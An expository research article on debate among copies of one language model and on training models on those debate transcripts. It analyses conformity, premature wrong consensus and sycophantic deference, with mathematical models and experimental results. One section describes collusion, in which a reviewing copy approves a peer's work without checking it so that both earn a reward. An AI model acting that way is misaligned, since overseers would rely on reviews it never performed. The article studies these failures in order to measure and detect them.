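# Conformity and premature agreement when language agents train on their own dialogues

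## How a model comes to train on conversations with its own copies

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a large amount of human writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. For this later training, they increasingly use text that models wrote. Some of that text comes from conversations among copies of a single model, all with the same weights. Several copies answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the developers then train the model on the transcripts.

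Such data is attractive because no human expert has to write or label it. The worry is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and defer to one another easily, so training on their conversations could reward agreement rather than correctness. In *Introspective Experience from Conversational Environments as a Path to Better Learning*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Musat, Tolins and colleagues (2026) argue that models should learn reasoning from dialogue, including dialogue among several voices of one model, but warn that the learning signal in debates among agents is "often agreement rather than truth".

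### Why copies of one model disagree

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes language agents as systems built on language models that follow instructions to carry out tasks in real or simulated environments. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) emphasizes a loop in which an agent takes in observations, updates its memory, decides, acts, and adjusts to the outcome. The loop is simpler in a conversation among copies of a model, where each agent is a copy plus a prompt, its observations are the other copies' messages, and its only action is to write another message.

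Copies of a model with identical weights can give different answers to the same prompt. In the formal definition that Liu and colleagues use, a language model is a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over texts, and the reply is a random draw from that distribution. The model draws one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Higher values flatten the distribution, so the same prompt sent twice may produce different replies. For computer code, *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the difference can be anything from a renamed variable to a different algorithm.

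A model's output can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to how servers batch many users' requests together. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, rounding makes the sums differ slightly, and the output can change. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave the same prompt to five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o at temperature zero, and the copies disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 multiple-choice questions.

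### How a debate runs

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that much later work builds on. In its main experiments, three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind the early ChatGPT, first answered a question separately. Each copy then received the others' responses and was told to update its own, a step that could repeat for several rounds. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) formalizes this rule so that in every round after the first, each agent draws a new response from its model, given the question, the other agents' previous responses and its own. After the last round, the majority answer becomes the group's answer. The copies cooperate throughout, whereas in an older proposal by Irving and colleagues, also called debate, the agents argue before a human judge. "Competitive debate" is a safer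 name for that kind of contest.

The first results were encouraging, but the evidence that discussion adds something to voting came mainly from arithmetic. On 100 arithmetic problems, debate got 81.8% right, against 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. On 100 school mathematics problems, debate led the vote by only 85.0% to 81.0%, with an uncertainty of nearly four points on each figure, and it generated more text per question. The tests of factual knowledge did not include a vote.

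Du and colleagues also found that the copies almost always converged on an answer. In some debates every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still found the right one, which a vote on their first answers could not have done. In others the group settled on a wrong answer, and the copies then affirmed it with confidence. Copies that all gave the same answer at first were hard to shift, while copies that disagreed at first changed their answers quickly.

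The researchers called the models relatively "agreeable" and suggested instruction training or training on human feedback as a possible cause, but did not test this. Researchers studying sycophancy, the favouring of agreement over accuracy, have since examined that question. The copies were more stubborn when the prompt presented other agents' opinions only "as additional advice" than when it called for an update "based off the opinion of other agents". They also debated longer and gave better final answers. Some of the quick consensus must therefore have been premature agreement, reached before the copies had weighed the available evidence and objections.

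Debate takes a lot of compute because every question needs several copies of the model and several rounds. The same paper therefore proposed using the debates as training data to teach the model to give the improved answer directly.

### From a conversation to new weights

A model's weights stay fixed during a debate. If a copy drops its answer after reading two others, the change lasts only for that conversation, and the same model, asked afresh, is exactly as likely as before to give the original answer. Training changes the weights, which affects every later conversation, including those in which the model answers alone. How copies behave in a debate is therefore a separate question from what training on debates does to the model. Copies that constantly follow one another might learn to stop if developers select the right transcripts, and copies that debate well might pick up bad habits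 if training rewards agreement.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out the main training methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example texts and makes each next token of the example more probable. It is imitation, and the model gets no example of what to avoid.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses, assigns each a number (the reward), and makes well-rewarded responses more probable. The reward may come from a second model trained on human judgments, or from a program that checks the result.
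- Preference learning uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation, a common variant, adjusts the weights on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model.

A finished debate can supply training data for supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preference learning. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) ran two-round debates among three copies of the same small model, repeating this for various models. They treated the majority's final answer, the majority label, as if it were correct, and divided the final responses into consensus responses, which matched it, and dissenting responses, which did not. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the consensus responses. In reinforcement learning, it wrote new responses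 and received a majority reward of 1 for each that matched the label and 0 for each that did not. For preference learning, they paired every consensus response with every dissenting one and marked the consensus response as better.

The argument for this is that an answer that persists through discussion probably has stronger reasoning behind it. An outside check, such as a known answer or a program that tests the result, can replace the label where one exists, leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. Repeating the cycle also risks model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-written data lose rare content and accumulate errors.

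### Three copies answer 42, 36 and 36

For example, a straight fence might have six panels, with a post at each end and one between neighbouring panels, and need six bolts per post. It has seven posts, so it needs 42 bolts, but counting one post per panel gives 36. Three copies of a model, asked how many bolts the fence needs, separately answer 42, 36 and 36. After they read one another's responses, the first copy writes that it must have miscounted the posts, and all three now answer 36. This is a wrong consensus, a state in which every agent gives the same incorrect answer.

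A split like this is common. A model that answers 36 in 60% of its samples and 42 in the rest will produce two 36s and one 42 in about 43% of trios (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran debates among three copies of the same model, for each of three models. When a 2–1 split ended in unanimity, the agents settled on the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. This usually does no harm, because the lone dissenter is often wrong too. But He (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, found that the minority was correct in roughly a quarter of divided cases, though the debates used three different models rather than copies. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), the agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions and ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer for 469 of them (23.9%).

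The training signal now depends on who decides what counts as correct, and on which responses the developers kept.

| Training method | Majority label (36) | Outside check (42) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitate all three final responses | No final response qualifies; the first copy's original response does |
| Reinforcement learning, new samples split as at first | +1/3 for each 36, −2/3 for each 42 | −1/3 for each 36, +2/3 for each 42 |
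| Preference learning, final responses | No pair | No pair |
| Preference learning, first responses | Prefer 36 to 42 | Prefer 42 to 36 |

The figures for reinforcement learning follow from a common rule, which Samanta and colleagues also use. The push on a response equals its reward minus the average reward of its group. With a majority reward, the two samples of 36 get 1 each and the sample of 42 gets 0, so the average is 2/3. The push is therefore +1/3 on each 36 and −2/3 on 42, so the correct answer is pushed down more strongly than either wrong answer is pushed up. With an outside check the signs reverse, but only while some copy still produces 42. If every new sample is 36, all the rewards are zero, so every push is zero and the model learns nothing about this question.

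Preference learning gets no training pair from this debate, because all three final responses give 36 and there is no dissenting response to compare them with. If the first copy had kept its correct answer, the debate would have produced two pairs, but a majority label would have marked the correct response as the worse one in both.

A record of only the final answers omits the most useful part of the dialogue. The line "36, 36, 36" does not show that one copy had the right answer and gave it up, or what it had read just before. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) measures the loss of correct answers as an oracle gap, the difference between how often at least one agent produces the correct answer and how often the team ends with it. On a set of hard mathematics problems, at least one Ministral-3-8B agent had the correct answer in 53.0% of cases, and the team finished with it in 20.7%.

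A training example with just the question and the answer 36 teaches the model something about fence problems, but adding the two peers' messages and the first copy's response also teaches it what to do when two others disagree with it. Samanta and colleagues compared preference learning with and without the peers' messages. On school mathematics problems, copies of their largest model averaged 81.2% correct in the final round after training with the messages and 78.0% after training without them.

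### Four results, and what would reveal each

Training on debates like this one could change the model in four ways. It could produce deference, where a copy that answered 42 abandons it more readily than before because the others say 36. It could produce shared error, where all three copies answer 36 before reading each other's responses. It could produce collusion, where copies break the task's rules by accepting or helping one another and are rewarded together. Or it could produce mutual correction, where the two copies that answered 36 read the response with 42, count the posts again and change their answer.

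All four raise agreement. Samanta and colleagues measure agreement as the share of copies that give the majority answer, which rises from two thirds to 100% in the fence example. It would have risen just as much if every copy had moved to 42. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had a panel of seven different models judge whether pieces of code were correct. On the 291 pieces for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In a matched test, asking the models to look again without seeing one another's verdicts reproduced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), more positive relations among the agents raised the share of disputed questions that ended in wrong consensus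 from 11.2% to 32.0%, and a wrong 2–1 majority still turned into a correct consensus less than 5% of the time.

Models sometimes change their answers when asked again, even without peer influence, so a measure of deference has to exclude those changes. Hao and colleagues took the questions on which their five copies disagreed and had each copy answer again under several conditions. With no peer information, 37% of the answers changed. Among the copies that kept their answers in that test, 29.3% adopted a peer's answer when they saw the peers' answers without reasons. This is conformity in the strict sense, a move toward an answer because others hold it. It was not always harmful. Of the 960 changes, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. If this rate of conformity rises after training, the training has taught deference, and it has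 done harm if changes from right to wrong also rise.

To test for shared error, the experimenter has the copies answer separately, without any conversation, and counts how often they all give the same wrong answer. Batra and colleagues add a measure of how far copies succeed and fail together. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' correctness, three copies are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters. This value is three when their errors are unrelated and one when they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate it had fallen to between 1.02 and 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reconsidered alone for as many rounds. Debate caused this fall without any change to the weights. If trained copies that have exchanged no messages show a similar fall and also give the same wrong answer more often, the shared error has become part of the weights.

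Collusion can appear only where copies can affect one another's reward. Suppose one copy writes the answer 36, a second reviews it, and both earn a reward if the review is favourable. The reviewer can then earn the reward by approving the answer without counting the posts, whether or not it intends to collude. An experimenter can test for this by giving the reviewer work with known faults and measuring how often it approves what an outside check rejects. A careless or incompetent reviewer might also approve faulty work, so the experimenter should repeat the test with a reward for finding faults. If the model catches the missing post when rewarded for finding faults but overlooks it when rewarded for approval, lack of ability doesn't explain the approval.

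Testing for mutual correction requires questions with known answers and cases where only a minority is correct. Hao and colleagues built such cases by fixing how many of a copy's four peers were right. Accuracy was 5.6% when no peers were right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three, so the copies' answers depended largely on how many peers were right. Training that taught correction would raise the 14.0% figure, where one right answer faces three wrong ones, without making copies that start out right more likely to switch to a wrong answer. The tests before and after training have to use the same recorded peer messages, because otherwise a model that has learned to write more persuasive messages looks the same as one that has learned to give in.

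## Mathematical models of discussion among copies

The simplest mathematical model of a debate treats every message as a vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses such a model to explain why debate among copies often does no better than a vote on their first answers. In the model, a copy is on average exactly as likely to be right after reading its peers' answers as it was before. Other models let copies judge arguments, or make agreement spread more easily, and the average chance of being right can then rise or fall. All of these models describe a single conversation, not training.

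### A model that counts answers

Suppose a question has K possible answers and answer 1 is correct. For each answer k, an agent holds a positive belief weight α_k, which measures how strongly it leans toward that answer. The belief weights sum to S and last only for the conversation. They are separate from the network's weights. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities, one per answer, from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities, which here average α₁/S, …, α_K/S. It then draws an answer using those probabilities. Overall, the agent gives answer k with probability α_k/S, so its belief in the correct answer, p, is α₁/S.

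In each round the agent reads n answers and adds 1 to the belief weight of an answer every time it appears. If c of the n answers are correct, the new belief is (α₁ + c)/(S + n). The number c is random, but its expected value is n × q, where q is the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Since α₁ equals pS,

expected new belief = (pS + nq)/(S + n).

If q = p, the numerator is p(S + n), so the result is p again. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale. The standard example is the fortune of a gambler who plays only fair games.

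In the fence question, where 42 is right and 36 is wrong, let a copy start with belief weights of 1 for 42 and 2 for 36. Its belief in 42 is 1/3. Two peers with the same belief add 2/3 to the first weight and 4/3 to the second in expectation. The weights become 5/3 and 10/3, and 5/3 out of 5 is still 1/3. Real peers give whole answers, so the belief does move in any one debate:

| The two peers answer | Probability | New weights (42, 36) | New belief in 42 |
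|---|---|---|---|
| 42 and 42 | 1/9 | 3, 2 | 3/5 |
| One of each | 4/9 | 2, 3 | 2/5 |
| 36 and 36 | 4/9 | 1, 4 | 1/5 |

The three new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average 1/3. Choi and colleagues also let each agent count its own previous answer, which changes the size of the steps but not their average.

### Why agreement can rise while accuracy does not

The model is closely related to Pólya's urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. An early run of one colour makes that colour more likely later, so different urns drift toward different mixtures, although the average over many urns never changes. Debates in the counting model behave the same way. If three copies start with the weights 1 and 2 and count all three answers in each round, they are unanimous 33.3% of the time at first and 38.9% after one round, and the rate approaches about 46% in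 the long run. Beliefs spread toward 0 and 1, where copies agree more often, while expected accuracy stays at 1/3.

Real debates end in agreement far more often than that, but even full agreement can come without any gain in accuracy. If in every round each copy adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, itself included, the expected share of correct answers again stays constant, and the process stops only when everyone agrees. Three copies that start with 42, 36 and 36 end up agreeing on 42 a third of the time and on 36 two thirds of the time. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) likewise notes that debate can change the variance of beliefs, or the correlation between agents, without systematically raising expected correctness.

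Voting among independent copies can raise or lower accuracy. Choi and colleagues prove that if each copy is more likely to give the correct answer than any other single answer, the chance that the vote selects it approaches 1 as the group grows. When five copies choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. Voting also magnifies a leaning toward a wrong answer. If three copies each give the correct answer, 42, with probability 1/3, a majority gives it only 26% of the time.

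If the counting model fully described the discussion, the copies' final responses would be no more accurate, on average, than their first ones. Keeping only the responses that match the majority could still improve training data taken from the transcripts, but a vote on the first answers would do that without any discussion.

### How flat the accuracy record is

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small open model on seven sets of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the first answers averaged 76.9% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The researchers also tracked the copies' mean individual accuracy from round to round. For Qwen, it hardly changed on most tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, for example, it went from 79.0% in round 1 to 78.7% in round 5. On formal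 logic, however, it fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a fair game, where expected accuracy would stay the same.

A more direct test started from a given state of a formal-logic debate and ran the next round five times. Mean accuracy after the round was within 2.3 points of the mean before it. This supports the martingale as an approximation, but the test could easily miss a drift of a point or two per round, which would add up over several rounds.

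The record may also leave out the largest change. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic and 87.1% on school mathematics, but the means for round 1 are 54.0% and 77.4%. The paper's notation assigns the first, independent answers to round 0, so if the record follows that notation, it begins after the copies have read one another's answers. Peer influence need not explain the whole drop, because Choi and colleagues cut responses off at 512 tokens and longer debate responses may have lost their endings. Either way, the flat stretch shows that later rounds add little, but it is weaker evidence about the first exchange.

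### Adding a judgement of the arguments

A copy that reads a peer's reasoning might notice a missing fence post, which the counting model does not allow for. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, therefore add a term for private critique. After reading the messages, the agent distributes some extra belief weight according to its own assessment of them. Let m be the total extra weight per round, b the part of it that goes to the correct answer, and w the weight of each peer's vote, which was 1 in the counting model. If the peers are on average as accurate as the agent, then

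expected new belief = p + δ/(S + m + wn), where δ = (expected b) − mp.

The quantity δ is the critique advantage. In the fence example, one unit of critique placed on 42 brings the expected weights to 8/3 and 10/3, so the belief rises from 1/3 to 4/9. The formula gives the same gain of 1/9, since δ is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and the divisor is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. One unit placed on 36 instead would lower the belief to 5/18.

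A critique that picks 42 one time in three has no effect on average, because the copy was already that likely to answer 42. Critique helps only if the copy is better at judging finished arguments than at answering the question. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, since the same network does both. The theorem gives a condition on δ for debate to correct mistakes, and Liu and colleagues use it to motivate a way of training models on debates.

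Even a lasting advantage brings slow progress in this model. If δ is at least some positive number μ in every round, and each round adds C = m + wn to the total belief weight, the guaranteed gains in successive rounds are μ/(S + C), μ/(S + 2C), μ/(S + 3C), and so on. They shrink because the critique stays the same size while the old votes it has to outweigh accumulate. Their sum therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. With S = 3, C = 3 and μ = 0.1, ten rounds guarantee a gain of 6.7 percentage points and a hundred rounds guarantee 14.0.

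That slowdown depends on how the model treats memory. In the usual procedure a copy reads only the latest messages, so early votes affect it only through their influence on later ones, and it is not obvious that votes accumulate. The slowdown also has a second cause, which does not depend on memory: δ can never exceed m(1 − p), and this limit shrinks as the copy approaches certainty.

Liu and colleagues could not observe δ directly, so they counted changed answers among five copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which they had trained on mathematics but not on debate. Averaged over four sets of mathematics problems, 5.3% of answers went from wrong to right after one round and 3.3% went from right to wrong. The net change was positive on three sets and negative on MATH500, the easiest for this model. These counts mix the effect of critique with the influence of the peers' votes, but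 they show that the average can drift in either direction.

### How many voters five copies amount to

A vote benefits from numbers only if the voters make different mistakes. Score each copy 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has variance v = p(1 − p), and two scores have covariance rv, where r is the correlation between them. The share of N copies that are right is the sum of the scores divided by N, so its variance is

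[Nv + N(N − 1)rv]/N² = v[1 + (N − 1)r]/N.

A group of M independent voters would have a variance of v/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

With r = 0.5, five copies count as about 1.7 independent voters and a hundred copies count as 1.98. The equivalent number of independent voters cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2, however many copies are added. Batra and colleagues applied the three-copy case of this formula to their debates.

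The correlation comes from shared difficulty and from discussion. Before copies read one another, their answers to any single question are independent, since each makes its own random draw. Their scores over a whole set of questions are still correlated, because the same questions are hard for all of them. If every copy is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, r is 0.64, and five copies count as 1.4 independent ones. Adding copies then makes the vote more reliably right on the first half and more reliably wrong on the second. Discussion also makes the copies' answers to each question correlated.

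Liu and colleagues combine this shrinkage with the slowing gains from critique to explain why accuracy in debates often rises for a round or two and then falls. The explanation is plausible, but their formal bound is too loose to confirm it for small groups. They show that a vote goes wrong with probability at most K/(MΔ²), where K is the number of possible answers, M is the effective number of voters, and Δ is the correct answer's lead in probability over the next most probable one. With two possible answers, 1.7 effective voters and a lead of 20 percentage points, the bound is about 30, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

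In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if errors were random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture picked the same wrong option more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and architecture.

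The 60% matters for whether a wrong answer can win the vote, but it is not a value of r, so it does not belong in the formula above. Suppose copies give the correct answer 40% of the time. If their errors are spread evenly over six other answers, each gets 10%, and a vote among many copies is nearly always right. If all the errors fall on one answer, it gets the remaining 60%, and the vote is nearly always wrong. Kim and colleagues did not compare copies of one model, but copies share everything that made related models err alike.

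### When agreement multiplies

In the counting model, a third peer with the same answer adds no more than the first did. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, start from a different picture, in which repetition is much more powerful. They assume that a model first infers a latent concept, an underlying idea of what the question is about, and then writes its response from that concept. Every message it reads is evidence about the concept. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a concept is proportional to

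(its probability given the question alone) × (the probability that it would produce message 1) × (the same for message 2) × …

The effects of peers' messages therefore multiply. Suppose a copy favours the right way of counting fence posts by 2 to 1, and each message with the answer 36 is three times as likely under the wrong way as under the right one. After two such messages, the odds are 2 to 9, and the copy's belief in the right way has fallen from 67% to 18%. After three, it is 7%. In the counting model, a copy that starts with weights of 2 and 1 would still believe in the right way with probability 40% after two wrong answers and 33% after three.

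Estornell and Liu derive three results from this. First, with identical agents, the chance that a round changes the group's most likely concept approaches zero as the number of agents grows. Second, if many messages point to the same concept, then in the limit that concept alone determines the next response, regardless of the question or any dissenting messages. Third, expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share the same misconception, meaning a wrong concept that, according to the model, explains more than half of the relevant questions better than the true concept does. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) describes the process as compounding, since the copies already lean toward the error and each agreeing peer pushes them further.

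Both models predict that a very large group of copies will stop changing, but at different points. In the counting model, a large group with a belief of 1/3 stays at 1/3, and two thirds of its members keep answering 36. In Estornell and Liu's latent-concept model, everyone ends up with one concept. The evidence favours the latent-concept model, since Du and colleagues found that copies almost always converged. Batra and colleagues' results also support it. If a group adopted a random member's answer, a 2–1 split would end in the majority's answer 67% of the time. In their debates that ended in unanimity, the majority prevailed more often than that, which could be because majorities have more than proportional influence or because they more often had the better argument.

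Estornell and Liu also tested this pull by giving models eleven responses and varying how many supported a target answer. The models became more likely to repeat the target as that number rose. Yet answers still changed considerably in their debates among a few identical copies. Six copies of GPT-3.5 reached 88% on arithmetic after ten rounds, compared with 53% for a single copy. This result does not contradict the theorems, because the comparison does not separate discussion from voting and the theorems concern the limit of very many agents or messages. For the same reason, the theorems cannot predict how three or five copies will behave.

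A stronger pull toward the majority helps or harms depending on whether the majority is right at the start. Choi and colleagues tried a rule under which a copy kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 75.2% because the majority was usually right, but a simple vote still did better, at 76.9%. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* adapts models of social dynamics from physics and predicts that the group shifts abruptly to a shared bias once conformity passes a critical threshold. That threshold depends on the models' initial bias and on the randomness of their sampling.

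### Peers who are better, worse or more stubborn

The martingale result holds only if the agents whose answers a copy reads are, on average, as accurate as the copy itself. In the counting model, identical copies that read every answer meet this condition, because they start with the same belief weights and add the same answers. The condition can fail once copies read different answers. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where the two at the ends never read each other's answers. After one round the agents' beliefs can differ, and the middle agent's next step is then no longer neutral.

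For unequal peers, the general formula of Liu and colleagues has an extra term, wn(q − p)/(S + m + wn). A copy at 1/3 that reads two peers at 2/3 rises to 7/15 in expectation, even without critique, but the peers that read it lose accuracy. If all agents read one another and have the same total belief weight, the gains and losses cancel, and the group's average still does not change.

The average belief can change if some agents are harder to sway than others. Suppose two agents read only each other, and one has belief 2/3 in the correct answer while the other has belief 1/3. If the more accurate agent has a total belief weight of 9 and the other has 3, their expected beliefs after one exchange are 0.63 and 0.42, and the average rises from 0.50 to 0.525. If the weights are swapped, the average falls to 0.475. Debate can therefore improve answers without any agent evaluating an argument, provided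 that agents who are right are harder to sway than agents who are wrong.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this model to agents that state their confidence and give more weight to confident peers. The paper shows that beliefs drift toward the correct answer if confidence correlates with correctness. Models are often confident when wrong, so Zhu and colleagues had to train theirs both to report confidence accurately and to use it.

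Their second proposal is to start the debate with a deliberately varied set of answers, which makes it more likely that a correct one is present. The proof that this helps assumes that having more distinct starting answers never lowers the chance of success, but it can. For example, if a model gives the correct answer, 42, three times and the wrong answers 36 and 30 once each, choosing one of each for a three-way debate cuts the share of correct answers from three fifths to one third. In their experiments, the two changes still beat both ordinary debate and voting on six sets of questions.

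### Arguments that count as more than votes

The counting model reduces each message to its final answer, so it leaves out any effect of the message's other content. Accuracy drifts upward during debate if copies find good reasoning more persuasive than bad reasoning, but it can drift downward if something else about a message persuades them.

Liu and colleagues describe a case of the second kind. Five copies had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. One copy went on to find the coefficient of k, which the problem had not asked for, and gave 2 as its final answer. Over two rounds more copies switched to that answer, although most had begun with the correct one. On MATH500, wrong responses averaged about 7,100 tokens before the debate, and correct ones about 2,200. Liu and colleagues suspect that long wrong responses dominated what the copies read. They did not vary the length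 while holding the answer fixed, so length may only be a sign that the problem had confused the model anyway. A simple count of answers gives short and long messages equal weight, so a tendency to follow the longer text would break the martingale even among perfectly matched copies.

In the latent-concept model, a message's content matters only through the concept that the reader infers from it. The model also multiplies the messages' probabilities as if each message were separate evidence. But when three copies make the same off-by-one error, they are repeating one mistake, and a careful reader would discount their agreement.

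The counting model may not apply to open-ended work. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative tasks have no fixed list of answers to count, so the martingale result need not hold and discussion could raise quality. Choi and colleagues argue that one could count clusters of similar responses instead. In their test on summaries of 30 news articles, a standard measure of word overlap with a human-written summary rose only from 0.269 to 0.283 over three rounds. The sample was small, and word overlap is a poor guide to whether a summary has become more accurate.

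## Do copies correct or follow one another when nothing is trained?

Copies with fixed weights both correct and follow one another. When they debate, they fix some wrong answers but also change some right answers to wrong ones, and the balance depends on the model and the task. Much of the improvement credited to discussion also appears when each copy reviews its own answer, and much of the apparent deference to peers also appears when the prompt repeats an answer without naming any peer. Because these experiments don't update the weights, they describe the transcripts a developer would have to train on but can't show what a model would learn from them.

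### Debates that end below a simple vote

The simplest test compares a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after discussion. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* applied it to groups of three agents, drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. The agents debated for two rounds on common-sense questions, school mathematics and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with five samples of 100 questions from each. Groups made up of three copies of one model lost accuracy in six of nine comparisons. Llama's accuracy fell on every test, by 3.4 to 4.4 points. Mistral's fell from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU, about the score expected from guessing among four options, but rose from 43.6% to 46.4% on school mathematics. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy changed by less than a point on every test, well within sampling error.

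Mixing models did not reliably prevent the loss of accuracy. On the common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups, mixed or not, and a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents lost 12 points on MMLU. However, a group with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points on MMLU. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. This suggests peer influence, but the experiment never had agents reconsider alone, so some of the changes may have come from asking twice.

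Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, in groups of two and three over five rounds. Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. Let D be the number of questions on which the agents disagree at first and at least one of them is right. Let F be the number of those questions that do not end with every agent giving the correct answer. Then

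disagreement collapse rate = F/D.

F also includes debates in which disagreement persists, although the name suggests that it has vanished. If the fence debate ended with answers of 42, 42 and 36, it would still count as a collapse even though the vote would be right.

On common-sense questions, the rate fell from 81.7% with two copies of Qwen to 43.4% with three, and from 86.4% to 49.4% with Llama. Yao and colleagues suggest that larger groups resist sycophancy better, but the way the copies' answers are split at the start could explain much of the difference. When two copies disagree, only one can be right, but three copies may start with two right, and the debate then succeeds if the third follows the majority.

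A single copy of Qwen scored 85.5% on the common-sense questions, while two debating copies scored 83.6% and three scored 85.6%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a single copy scored 66.5% and three debating copies scored 72.1%. Yao and colleagues did not compare these results with a vote on the copies' first answers, so voting alone might have produced the gain.

They also had another model, GPT-5-mini, score how much each agent echoed its peers without reasoning of its own. Across the common-sense debates, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents gave up correct answers. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they told the grader to look for answers that had changed to match other agents. An agent that gives up its answer in a disagreement will often switch to a peer's answer, whatever its reason.

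### What a second look achieves alone

*The Cost of Consensus* compares debate with self-correction. Ten copies of a model answered a question separately and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, along with their stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, each copy received a similar revision prompt but saw only its own previous answer. In another control, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone has an effect. The most common answer in the last round became the group's answer.

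The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and from five difficult MMLU subjects, which the paper calls MMLU-Hard. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Model and questions | One copy, one attempt | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
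| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

On GSM-Hard, Qwen was slightly more accurate with self-correction than with debate, and self-correction used less than a third of the tokens. Debate seems to more than double Qwen's accuracy there when compared only with a single attempt. Debate did not beat self-correction in any row, although the differences for Llama are too small to be conclusive. Qwen's GSM-Hard result used 1,017 problems and the others used 100 questions each, all with three runs.

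Qwen did no better after reading relevant arguments than after reading irrelevant ones. The irrelevant ones were coherent solutions to other problems, so they may have reminded the copies of useful methods, but they gave no information about the answer to the current problem.

The oracle gap mentioned earlier comes from Ministral's debates on GSM-Hard, where at least one copy was right in 53.0% of cases and the team in 20.7%. Discussion does not explain the whole gap of 32.3 points, because it was already 29.3 points before the copies had read one another's answers, when at least one was right in 57.0% of cases and the vote in 27.7%. When ten copies try a hard problem, one will often find the answer while others share a mistake, so the right answer can lose the vote. Self-correction reduced the gap to 18.7 points.

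Debate did harm Ministral, though. In 100 runs, a third of the total, self-correction ended with the right answer and debate did not, while the reverse happened in 5.7%. In 56 of those 100 runs, most of the copies had been right before the debate began.

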